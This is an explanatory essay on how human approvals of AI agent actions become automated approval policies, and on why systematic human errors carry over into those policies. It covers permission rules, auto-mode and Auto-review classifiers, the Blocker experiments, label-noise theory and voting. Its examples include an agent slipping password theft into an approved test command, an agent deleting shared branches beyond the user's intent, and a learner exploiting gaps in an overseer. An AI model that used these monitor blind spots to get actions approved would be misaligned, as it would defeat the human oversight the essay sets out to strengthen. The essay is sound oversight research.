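# Systematic errors in human approvals of AI actions

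## How human approvals are used to automate oversight

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending data. Some of these actions can do damage, so many agents ask a person for permission first. Developers also use people's answers to build or test software that decides in their place. If people make systematic errors in their answers, the software can end up making the same errors.

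When Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is about to run a project's tests, it shows the user a box titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that carries out typed commands), with the description "Run the test suite" and the command itself, `npm test`. In the version Anthropic documents, the user can refuse the command or approve it just this once. The user can also approve it and either choose "don't ask again" for anything that fits the pattern `npm test *` or turn on auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place.

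The person who answers is the *approver*. An *approval policy* is a rule or model that allows, denies or escalates proposed actions (passes the question back to someone) in place of a person. A "learned" policy is one fitted to human decisions. A user who picks "don't ask again" has created an approval policy with one rule.

A developer can make a mistake by either approving or denying an agent's action. A *false approval* allows an action that a fully informed, attentive approver would have denied. For example, the command `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test". An agent might edit that file so that the command also uploads the developer's passwords, and the developer, who has already approved `npm test` forty times that week, might approve it again. A *false denial* blocks an action that such an approver would have allowed. For example, the developer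 might refuse `lsof -i :3000` because it looks odd, although it only lists the programs using a network port.

Let x be the features of an action and its situation, such as the text of the command, the files it touches and the number of prompts the developer has already answered that day. Errors are *random* if P(error | x) is the same for every x, as when a developer's finger slips on one prompt in fifty, whatever the prompt shows. They are *systematic* if P(error | x) is higher for some x than for others, so that someone who knows x can predict where mistakes are more likely, even if they don't happen every time. Suppose two developers each get 20 prompts in 1,000 wrong, the first at random and the second only on dangerous commands that begin with `npm`. Their error rates are equal, but a policy fitted to the second developer's record can learn to approve dangerous `npm` commands.

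### Wrong by which standard

Calling an approval wrong requires a standard for the right answer, and there are at least three: what the user prefers, what the task authorised, and what is safe. These standards often agree, but not always.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, judged agents' actions separately by task authorisation and by personal preference, because the two can conflict. Preference meant whether the participant wanted the assistant to take each kind of action without asking, check first, or never take it. For example, a user may ask an agent to commit a change to a project's history but still want to see each commit beforehand.

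Authorisation also differs from technical permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, in an incident described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

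Actions that people ask for are sometimes harmful. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model grade real Claude Code sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database scored about 7 for severity whether or not anyone had requested it, while overwriting a scratch file scored 0.

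False approval and false denial are defined by what a hypothetical approver would decide if they were paying attention and knew the task, the consequences and their own wishes. All three standards affect that decision. This definition's main advantage is separating errors from preferences. A developer who refuses every change to a program's public interface because they want to write those parts by hand makes no false denials, since they would still refuse with full information. It would be a false denial if another developer refused one of those changes because they misread it.

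The standard is harder to apply when the approver acts for somebody else. A fully informed employee might willingly send company code to a personal account. Coding tools deal with this by setting limits that the user's consent cannot lift. Anthropic says auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, however the user words the request. Anyone who measures approval errors therefore has to decide whose informed judgement counts, or a disagreement between an employee and an employer will be recorded as a mistake.

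### From single answers to policies

A standing rule is the most direct way to turn an approval into a policy. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for `npm test *`, Claude Code writes a rule to a settings file that applies to every later session in that repository (the folder that holds the project and its history). The asterisk stands for any text, so one click covers commands that the user has never seen. Anthropic limits this somewhat by offering the option only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. But the rule matches a command's text, not its effect, so the password-stealing test command from the earlier example would run in Manual mode without a prompt. Even if the user was right to approve the original command, the rule extends that approval to situations the user was not judging.

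Users also write rules by hand, and these tend to be broader. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some Bash commands. Many of those rules cover interpreters such as `python`, which can run any code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command starting with `python`. Among the 21 proposed permission systems surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), the research prototypes IsolateGPT and GAAP also treat a user's decision as a policy update and apply it mechanically to later requests.

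Past approvals can also serve as evidence of consent. Even if the user has not saved a rule, an automated reviewer with access to the session's history may take an earlier approval as covering a similar action now. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep this inference narrow. Anthropic says that to clear a blocked action in Claude Code's auto mode, the user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too vague because it does not say which branch the agent may overwrite. The approval then covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing one. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user who overrides a denial gets a single retry of that exact action. These limits matter because some of the actions that auto mode should have blocked got through when it misread an approval as consent for something else. Narrow wording does not help if the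 user gave the earlier approval without paying attention, because the reviewer still treats it as a considered decision.

Developers also test automated approvers against human decisions. Before OpenAI adopted its automated reviewer internally, Trębacz and colleagues measured how often it accepted requests that users had approved, using a sample of sessions from March 2026. This kind of test counts agreement with users as success, so it penalizes a reviewer for correctly stopping an action that the user approved by mistake. OpenAI used the comparison to judge convenience and tested safety on constructed cases, which limits the effect of this flaw.

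Tests built from denials omit dangerous actions that people approved and nobody noticed later. Anthropic's test, for example, uses 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, all from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If employees overlook some kinds of danger more than others, those kinds will be underrepresented in the test.

The remaining route is imitation: collect many decisions and fit a model that predicts the next one.

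### Learning to imitate the person who intervenes

Researchers trained models to imitate human overseers before today's agents existed. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Such a program normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable when a single mistake is a disaster. Saunders and colleagues therefore had a person check each proposed action before the program took it. If the action was catastrophic in the current state, the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. The system stored every pair of state and proposed action with a label, blocked or not blocked, and a neural network called the Blocker learned to reproduce the labels. The Blocker then permanently replaced the person.

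The experiments used three Atari games, each with one event defined as a catastrophe. In Pong it was the paddle going near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders the player shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner the player losing a life on the first level. Two of the researchers oversaw the play themselves for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down. They set the Blocker's threshold to err on the side of blocking too much, and the game then ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

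In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophe occurred and the learner still became good at the game. The Pong Blocker also worked on programs other than the one it had learned from, including one that the researchers had earlier rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it, but did not stop entirely.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed outright. In Road Runner, a well-timed death on the first level earns extra points because the player gets to repeat an easy stretch, and learning programs tend to discover this. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing it, but after 16 million frames the learner had found another. It moved along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to block this because that position looks different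 from the rest of the game. The death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the network. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Saunders and colleagues report no other change between the two versions, so the human mistakes had probably caused much of the harm, although retraining alone can change which actions a network misjudges. They did not sort the mistakes into random and systematic ones. Even so, the episode shows that a modest number of wrong labels can matter a great deal when the supervised program is, in effect, searching for actions its supervisor lets through.

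Labour was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues write the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. But ρ was low only because a beginner at Pong blunders constantly. Once the learner had improved, ρ rose to around 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have cost about 110 days of watching. An approval log from a competent coding agent has the same trouble. It consists almost entirely of harmless requests, and the cases from which a policy would have to learn refusal are few.

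Later work applies imitation directly to permission prompts. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu et al., 2025) predicted whether users would let an agent have particular data. It used each user's earlier decisions, self-reported traits such as concern for privacy, and the decisions of other users with similar answers, the technique shops use to recommend products. Wu and colleagues were encouraged to find that people decided fairly consistently both within and across domains. Consistency makes decisions easier to predict, but it is weaker evidence that they were good, because people can decide as consistently from habit as from preference.

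Hedwig, a coding agent presented by Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, learns while the developer works. It describes each proposed action by 13 numbers, among them the size of the change, how much of the code it could affect, whether it is security-sensitive, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions before. A logistic regression turns the numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

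p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x)),

where x is the list of numbers, w a list of weights and b a constant. Fixed prohibitions come first and no score can override them. In the demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 goes ahead with a line in the summary for later inspection, and one below 0.20 stops until the developer answers. After each answer the program adjusts the weights. In the standard form of this method the adjustment is proportional to (y − p)x, with y equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. Five approvals on a utility file, for instance, make later interruptions over that file less likely.

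A false approval sets y to 1 and moves the weights the same way as a correct one. It also raises the count of prior approvals, which is one of the 13 inputs, so a careless approval affects later decisions through both the weights and that input. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, and a version of it might use that record to give hasty answers less weight, but Shukla and colleagues do not test this.

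Hedwig takes an especially questionable shortcut when it infers that a developer who has approved at least 90% of past actions wants fewer check-ins. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so their average already exceeds this threshold. They may do so out of trust, after a long run of harmless requests, or from fatigue. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences because fatigue produces the same record.

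The evaluation of Hedwig does not show how it handles mistaken approvals, because its developers were synthetic and always answered according to their written profiles. Shukla and colleagues wrote profiles of a cautious and a permissive developer, generated 20 decisions from each, and replayed them three times. Over two small programming tasks with 11 write operations, Hedwig interrupted the cautious developer six times, including for all four operations on which a separate language model judged that this developer would want a say. It interrupted the permissive developer four times, although the judge saw no need for any interruptions. These results come from a single run.

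### How auto mode and Auto-review decide

Commercial products have taken a different approach. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in mid-2026 and found that they tended to offer either frequent prompts or automated review that users had little control over. Claude Code and Codex now each have an automated reviewer, which is a language model that applies written criteria.

Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic documents it in late 2026, checks each action in a fixed order. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules come first and usually decide the outcome, though auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder then go ahead automatically. Most remaining actions go to the classifier, the model that stands in for the approver. It receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple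 lookups, and the project's instruction file. Claude Code removes the results of those actions so that hostile text on a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. Anthropic's engineers explain that it also removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

The criteria are a long prompt with a fixed part and slots that users can edit, for instance to list trusted servers. The classifier checks the action against rules for blocking, then against exceptions, then against what the user has authorised. The many actions blocked by default include running code straight from the internet, deploying to live systems and overwriting shared history. According to the engineers, a quick filter checks every action that reaches the classifier, with instructions to err towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions that the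 filter flags. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex works without review inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox, a second Codex agent, whose only job is to judge such requests, replaces the human approver. This reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Unlike the classifier in auto mode, it receives the outputs of the agent's tools as well as the agent's visible messages. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can make read-only checks of its own. The policy is public, and a company can replace part of it with its own text. If a user overrides a denial, the reviewer still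 checks the retry and can refuse it if the policy puts that kind of action beyond the user's authority.

Neither company's published account describes fitting its reviewer to users' raw approvals and denials, which distinguishes both products from the Blocker and Hedwig. The Blocker learned only from its overseers' labels, so if they had missed some kind of catastrophe every time, nothing else in the system would have marked it as dangerous. Auto mode's rule against overwriting shared history, by contrast, applies even if every user would have approved the action. People who write such criteria can also overlook a danger or describe it badly, but their errors need not match those of tired users.

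Human approvals still influence automated oversight in other ways. A standing rule can settle an action before the automated reviewer receives it, and a user's consent can clear many of the reviewer's blocks. Engineers also adjust the reviewers based on people's decisions. Anthropic tuned its quick filter on 52 cases drawn partly from employees' denials, and OpenAI monitors how often users override Auto-review. Because engineers use such figures to decide where the written policy is too strict, a pattern in people's mistakes can affect the policy too.

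## Why more data removes random errors but not systematic ones

Collecting more approvals cancels out random errors if the policy follows the majority answer for each kind of request. Systematic errors may remain, because the majority answer can be wrong for some kinds of request.

In an invented example, 10,000 requests each look either familiar or unfamiliar and are either safe or dangerous. Approver A answers 10% of each of these four kinds wrongly. Approver B trusts what looks familiar. B wrongly denies 1% of the familiar safe requests and 60% of the unfamiliar safe ones, and wrongly approves 90% of the familiar dangerous requests and 10% of the unfamiliar dangerous ones. A policy then learns from one approver by copying the answer that approver gave more often for each kind of request.

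| Kind of request | Number | Right answer | A's errors | B's errors | Errors of policy trained on A | Errors of policy trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, safe | 9,000 | Allow | 900 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar, dangerous | 100 | Deny | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar, safe | 850 | Allow | 85 | 510 | 0 | 850 |
| Unfamiliar, dangerous | 50 | Deny | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,000 | 695 | 0 | 950 |

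B makes 30% fewer errors than A but produces a far worse policy. A answers 90% of requests of each kind correctly, so A's majority answer for each kind is correct. B answers most requests of two kinds incorrectly, and the policy trained on B applies B's majority answer to every request of those kinds. It denies all 850 unfamiliar safe requests, although B allowed 340 of them, and allows all 100 familiar dangerous ones, although B stopped ten. This policy matches B's answers 96% of the time, while the policy trained on A matches A's only 90% of the time, so agreement with the approver is a misleading measure of a policy's quality.

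More data makes A's majority answer more likely to be right and B's more likely to be wrong. If the record holds only five unfamiliar safe requests, A's majority answer is wrong with probability 0.9%, and B's with probability 68%. With 850 such requests, the probability that B's majority answer is right is below one in ten million.

A policy that copies the majority can make at most twice as many errors as the approver, because it gets a kind of action wrong only if the approver got at least half of that kind wrong. It comes close to that limit when the approver's errors are concentrated in kinds where they form a bare majority. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, works through a case in which an adversary chooses which training labels to corrupt. Changing slightly more than ε/2 of the labels is enough to give the learned rule an error rate of at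 least ε. Habits like B's can concentrate errors in the same way without an adversary.

### When the best rule survives

Researchers call wrong answers in training data *label noise*. To compare types of label noise, let p(x) be the probability that "allow" is the right answer to a request with features x. This probability is strictly between 0 and 1 if the features leave some doubt about the answer. When false approvals and false denials are equally bad, the best rule is to allow a request if p(x) is above ½.

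Let a(x) be the probability that the approver allows a dangerous request with features x, and d(x) the probability that the approver denies a safe one. The proportion of such requests that the approver allows is then

q(x) = (1 − d(x)) p(x) + a(x) (1 − p(x)),

a formula that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derive in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. Given enough data, a flexible policy learns q(x) and allows a request if q(x) is above ½. The best rule therefore survives if p(x) and q(x) are always on the same side of ½. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls such noise "class-preserving" and proves that no weaker condition is enough.

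**Uniform noise.** Here a(x) and d(x) both equal the same constant η for every request, as with approver A. This is random error, and Angluin and Laird (1988) proposed the model in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Suppose a rule has a true error rate of R. It disagrees with the record if the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability (1 − η)R, or if the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability η(1 − R). These add up to

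η + (1 − 2η)R.

If η is below ½, this sum rises with R, so the rule that disagrees least with the record in the long run is also the most accurate. Noise only increases the amount of data needed. If one of N candidate rules is perfect, then, as Diochnos shows, the learner can find a rule with an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²)

examples. For 1,000 candidate rules and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 13,000 examples if the approver errs 10% of the time, 212,000 at 40% and 21 million at 49%. Even then, an error rate below 5% promises little about rare dangers. In the four-kind example, a rule that allows everything has an error rate of only 1.5%.

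**Class-dependent noise.** Here a and d are still constants but differ from each other, so the chance of an error depends on whether the request is really safe or dangerous. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that this moves the threshold. If a + d is below 1, q(x) is above ½ exactly when

p(x) > (½ − a) / (1 − a − d).

The threshold on the right-hand side equals ½ only if a = d. Suppose an approver who dislikes holding up work allows 40% of dangerous requests but denies only 1% of safe ones. The threshold then drops to 0.17, so the policy will allow a request that has an 80% chance of being dangerous, even though the approver is right about most dangerous requests and nearly all safe ones.

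The shift in the threshold changes no decisions if the features fully determine whether a request is dangerous, because p(x) is then always 0 or 1 and any threshold between them gives the same result. But if the approver allows more than half of all dangerous requests, the threshold falls below zero and the policy allows everything. A developer who knows a and d can correct for the shift.

With **instance-dependent noise**, a(x) and d(x) vary with the request, as B's errors do with familiarity. Some of this noise is harmless, such as when an approver guesses more often on long commands than on short ones. Menon and colleagues prove that the best rule stays the same if a(x) and d(x) are equal and below ½ for every x, however much they vary between requests. More data therefore also removes the effect of systematic errors that are balanced in this way.

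*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves the converse, that no other noise preserves the best rule for every possible p(x). If the features settle every case, it is enough for a(x) and d(x) each to stay below ½. B fails even this condition, with a false approval rate of 90% on familiar requests and a false denial rate of 60% on unfamiliar ones.

Theorists often assume only that a(x) + d(x) is below 1. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains that this requires labels to be informative for each x, not just right on average. B meets that requirement, since the sum is 0.91 for familiar requests and 0.70 for unfamiliar ones. B denies 10% of familiar dangerous requests but only 1% of familiar safe ones, so a denial from B is evidence of danger, but a policy that follows the majority discards that evidence.

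### Why a better algorithm is not enough

Even a cleverer learning method would need to know how B errs to recover that evidence, and the record alone may not reveal this. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves this by constructing two situations that produce identical records.

In one version of the construction, 62.5% of requests of a certain kind are safe, and the approver's only mistake is to deny a fifth of the safe ones. In the other, only 37.5% are safe, and the approver's only mistake is to allow a fifth of the dangerous ones. The approver allows 50% of the requests in both versions. The best rule is to allow these requests in the first version and deny them in the second, but a learner that sees only the approver's answers can't tell which version it is in, even after a billion answers.

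Im and Grigas show that if a(x) + d(x) can be as large as ρ, every learning method has a worst case in which its expected error rate exceeds the best possible by at least ρ/16, whatever the sample size. This holds even if the data include some requests whose right answer is certain. Those requests can reveal the approver's error rates only if the rates are the same for all requests. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) similarly finds that in most classification problems, noisy labels do not determine the best rule.

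Identifying a systematic error takes evidence from outside the original data. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on errors in data extracted from scientific papers, concludes that statistics alone cannot distinguish a systematic error from the truth once most of the values share the error. For such data, physical laws or the origin of a number can sometimes settle the question. For approvals, a developer can use audit labels, which are careful judgements made independently of the original answers.

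These are worst-case results, and human errors are often less damaging. Zhu and colleagues studied photographs in ten categories, with 40% of the human labels wrong. They estimated that the errors changed the best answer for no more than 4% of the images. A simple classifier trained on those labels was right about 96% of the time. It used image features that another model had learned without the labels.

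Voting protects less against errors in approvals, however. With ten categories, errors can be scattered over nine wrong labels, so the right one can win with much less than half of the votes. A request to approve an action has only one wrong answer, so every error counts towards it. B errs on 7% of requests, but this changes the majority answer for 9.5% of them.

### Asking several people

Another remedy is to send each request to several approvers and record the majority answer. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) states and proves. If voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability above ½, adding voters makes the majority more accurate, and its probability of being right approaches 1. If each voter's probability is below ½, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and its probability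 of being right approaches 0.

If each of three independent approvers errs with probability e, the majority errs with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For e = 10%, the majority of three approvers is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if each approver has a 90% chance of allowing a dangerous familiar command, the majority allows it 97.2% of the time. The same calculation for all 10,000 requests gives the following expected numbers of errors.

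| Approvers per request | Total errors, approvers like A | Total errors, approvers like B | B-type: familiar dangerous requests allowed | B-type: unfamiliar safe requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 695 | 90 | 510 |
| 3 | 280 | 652 | 97 | 551 |
| 5 | 86 | 680 | 99 | 580 |
| 7 | 27 | 704 | 100 | 604 |
| Very many | 0 | 950 | 100 | 850 |

A panel of three approvers like B makes fewer errors in total than one, because voting corrects nearly all of the 90 false denials of familiar safe requests. But the panel also approves more dangerous commands, which a developer who looked only at the total would miss. With seven approvers, the total is higher than with one, and as the panel grows, the total approaches the 950 errors of the policy trained on B alone.

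The table assumes that approvers err independently within each kind of request. They may also share errors for other reasons, which makes voting less useful even where each approver is usually right. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three AI classifiers that used the same underlying model to identify speakers at city council meetings. Individually, they were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. Independent classifiers with those accuracies would reach about 94% by majority vote, but the actual vote reached 87.7%, only one point above the best single classifier.

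*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones. It compared the panel's accuracy with that of simulated judges that had the same error rates on items of similar difficulty but voted independently. This comparison separates errors that judges share because an item is hard from errors they share for some other reason.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found similar evidence about people in a forecasting tournament where some participants worked in teams and could see one another's forecasts. After adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster skill, pairs from the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who shared only the same training had no extra errors in common. Team membership may not have been random, so the comparison does not prove that seeing other forecasts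 caused the overlap. Still, it is a reason to hide colleagues' answers from approvers whose votes are supposed to be independent.

Asking the same question again can also fail to remove errors if some items are repeatedly mislabelled. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) simulated ten rounds of mislabelling. Class-dependent noise was spread evenly over the items in each class, whereas instance-dependent noise, which a language model generated, repeatedly affected the same items.

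Voting could still work if the person combining the votes knew how reliable each approver was on each kind of request, but the votes alone do not provide this information. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) compares majority voting with an ideal method that uses this information, and finds that the ideal method succeeds under weaker conditions. For example, if an approver is known to be wrong 90% of the time about familiar dangerous commands, reversing their answers makes them right 90% of the time.

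### When the policy outputs probabilities

Many policies produce a score instead of a yes or no, and even random errors permanently affect that score. A policy that learns A's approval rates perfectly gives every safe request a score of 0.90 and every dangerous one 0.10. More data makes these scores more precise but never moves them to 1 and 0.

This does not matter if the cutoff is ½. However, a developer who considers false approvals much worse than false denials may want to allow only requests that are at least 95% likely to be safe. No request scores 0.95 or higher, so the policy would allow nothing. No request even scores above 0.90, Hedwig's cutoff for silent actions.

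Menon and colleagues give the correction for errors that are equally likely in both directions. Requiring p(x) > t is the same as requiring

q(x) > t + f(x)(1 − 2t),

where f(x) is the error rate for requests with features x. For t = 0.95 and an error rate of 10%, the right cutoff is 0.86. Only t = ½ needs no adjustment. If the error rate varies between requests, so does the cutoff, and the developer has to know the rate for each of them.

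Label noise affects the ranking of requests less than it affects their scores. With class-dependent noise, q(x) = a + (1 − a − d)p(x), which rises with p(x) as long as a + d is below 1, so safer requests still get higher scores. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out that the only remaining difficulty is choosing the cutoff.

B's errors also make the ranking wrong, so no single cutoff separates safe requests from dangerous ones. A policy that learns B's approval rates scores familiar safe requests at 0.99, familiar dangerous ones at 0.90, unfamiliar safe ones at 0.40 and unfamiliar dangerous ones at 0.10. A cutoff of 0.95 stops every dangerous request but also denies all 850 unfamiliar safe ones. A cutoff of 0.25 allows those 850 but also allows all 100 familiar dangerous requests.

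Choosing between these cutoffs by counting errors would favour 0.25, which makes only 100, but all of them are false approvals. A policy that allows everything makes 150 errors, fewer than either human approver. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* describes a real case from the strategy game Diplomacy, in which players judged whether messages from other players were lies. They were right about 91.4% of messages, but would have been right about 94.9% if they had believed every one. Acting on their suspicions was better only if believing a lie was more than six times as harmful as making a false accusation.

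### When the policy cannot tell the kinds apart

So far the policy has been able to distinguish all four kinds of request. Suppose instead that it can tell only whether a request looks familiar. Of the 9,100 familiar requests, 9,000 are safe, and of the 900 unfamiliar ones, 850 are safe. The rule with the fewest errors is therefore to allow everything. This rule makes 150 errors, all false approvals, even if every label is correct. More labels can't help, because the policy lacks the information that separates safe requests from dangerous ones.

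Training this policy on A gives the same 150 errors. Training it on B gives 950 again, because B allowed only 345 of the 900 unfamiliar requests. B's record on familiar requests looks faultless if only the total number of approvals is checked. B approved 9,000 familiar requests, the same number that were safe, because its 90 false denials offset its 90 false approvals.

Otherwise tolerable approver errors can also become harmful when the policy lacks a relevant feature. Imagine 100 requests to download a file, 60 from safe addresses and 40 from dangerous ones. The approver wrongly denies 40% of the safe requests and makes no other mistakes. A policy that can check the address learns the right answer for both groups. A policy that can't check it has only the totals, 36 approvals and 64 denials, so it learns to deny everything. This produces 60 errors, whereas allowing everything would have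 produced 40. Menon and colleagues note that their guarantee for instance-dependent noise assumes the policy can use any rule, and may fail for a more limited policy.

Uniform noise is safer here, because the formula η + (1 − 2η)R applies to each rule separately, even if no available rule is perfect. This reasoning applies to a policy chosen to have the fewest disagreements with the record, but common training methods, including the logistic regression in Hedwig, minimise a smoother penalty that is easier to compute. Menon and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that, with such penalties and a restricted set of rules, even uniform noise can make a classifier no better than random guessing. The proof uses specially constructed data, so it doesn't show that this usually happens.

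The record may also lack information about the approver. Suppose someone allows 10% of dangerous commands in the morning and 70% in the evening, and the record does not show the time. If half of the commands arrive in the evening, the approver allows 40% overall, and the policy correctly learns to deny them. If three quarters arrive in the evening, the approver allows 55%, and the policy learns to allow them. Adding the time of day to the features would not be enough, because the policy would then learn to deny dangerous commands in the morning and allow them in the evening.

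## When the learner assumes the wrong model of the approver

The policies in the previous section copied the approver's answers. Some learners instead use the answers to estimate what the approver wants, then judge new requests by that estimate. This can work even for requests that look nothing like earlier ones. But the learner needs a *feedback model*, an assumption about how what the approver wants leads to decisions. If real approvers decide in some other way, the feedback model is *misspecified*, and the estimate can be wrong even after thousands of answers.

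Let u be the value of an action to the user. It is positive if the user is better off allowing the action and negative if the user is better off denying it. The usual feedback model makes the chance of approval a logistic function of u:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu)).

The constant β measures how closely the approver's decisions follow u. At β = 0, the approver allows each request with probability 50%. As β grows, the approver gets closer to allowing every request with a positive value and denying every request with a negative one. At β = 1, which the examples below use, the approver allows 73% of requests with u = 1 and 27% of those with u = −1. Researchers call this assumption Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality. Its general form makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e raised to β times the option's value. The logistic formula is the case with two options, where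 denying has a value of zero.

Hedwig uses the same curve to predict approvals. A curve that predicts approvals well is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem when a learner treats its predictions as a measure of what the user wants.

The logistic model allows for mistakes, but with β = 1 the approver errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|u|), which is below one half unless u = 0 and falls as the stakes rise. The majority answer is therefore right for every kind of request, so this model rules out approver B from the previous section.

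### An approver who trusts what is familiar

Suppose the real approver responds to u + b·f, where f is the familiarity of the request and b is the strength of the habit:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u + b·f)).

A learner that assumes the usual model converts each approval rate P back into a value with the formula ln(P / (1 − P)). With b = 4, the learner gets these results.

| Request | True value u | Familiarity f | Approval rate | Value the learner infers |
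|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, familiar | 1 | 1 | 99% | 5 |
| Harmful, familiar | −1 | 1 | 95% | 3 |
| Useful, strange | 1 | −0.5 | 27% | −1 |
| Harmful, strange | −1 | −0.5 | 5% | −3 |

The learner gets the sign wrong in the two middle rows. If it explains values by the features of requests, including familiarity, it gives familiarity a weight of 4 and so infers that the user values familiarity for its own sake. An agent acting on these inferred preferences would prefer the harmful familiar command to the useful unfamiliar one.

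More data makes the learner more confident in its wrong estimate. The harmful familiar command has a true value of −1, but after 100 prompts for it, the learner's 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 3.9, and after 10,000 prompts, from 2.9 to 3.1. Checking the learner's predictions against new decisions would not expose the error either, because the learner predicts this approver's decisions perfectly.

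Removing familiarity from the features helps only if no other feature is a proxy for it. If most familiar commands begin with `npm`, the learner can infer that the user values `npm`.

### "Does not mind" and "did not look"

An approver who does not read most prompts causes a different distortion. Suppose this approver reads a share r of prompts, decides those by the logistic formula, and allows the rest unread:

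P(allow) = (1 − r) + r / (1 + e^(−u)).

If r is 20%, the approver allows 95% of requests with u = 1, 85% of those with u = −1 and 80% of those with u = −5. The learner then infers u to be about 2.9, 1.8 and 1.4. It ranks the requests correctly, which it didn't do with the familiarity-driven approver, but it concludes that the user mildly wants even a disastrous action. Approvers may also read familiar prompts less often than strange ones, and then the ranking can be wrong too.

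A learner that knew r could correct for it, but it cannot infer r from the decisions alone. Two developers might each allow 90% of an agent's requests to install new packages. One reads every prompt and mostly doesn't mind (u is about 2.2). The other objects to every installation but reads only one prompt in ten, denying that one and allowing the rest unread. If the second developer reads prompts at random, the learner cannot tell the two records apart, however long they get. Yet it should allow installations for the first developer and deny them for the second.

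Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which states what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A learner sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce that behaviour. The learner in their proof already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

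The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that three trivial explanations are always about as simple as any other. For an approver they would be:

- The user wants nothing in particular and gives these answers regardless, as someone would who never looks.
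- The user wanted exactly what each answer produced, as someone would who does not mind.
- The user wanted the opposite of every answer and always chooses what they want least.

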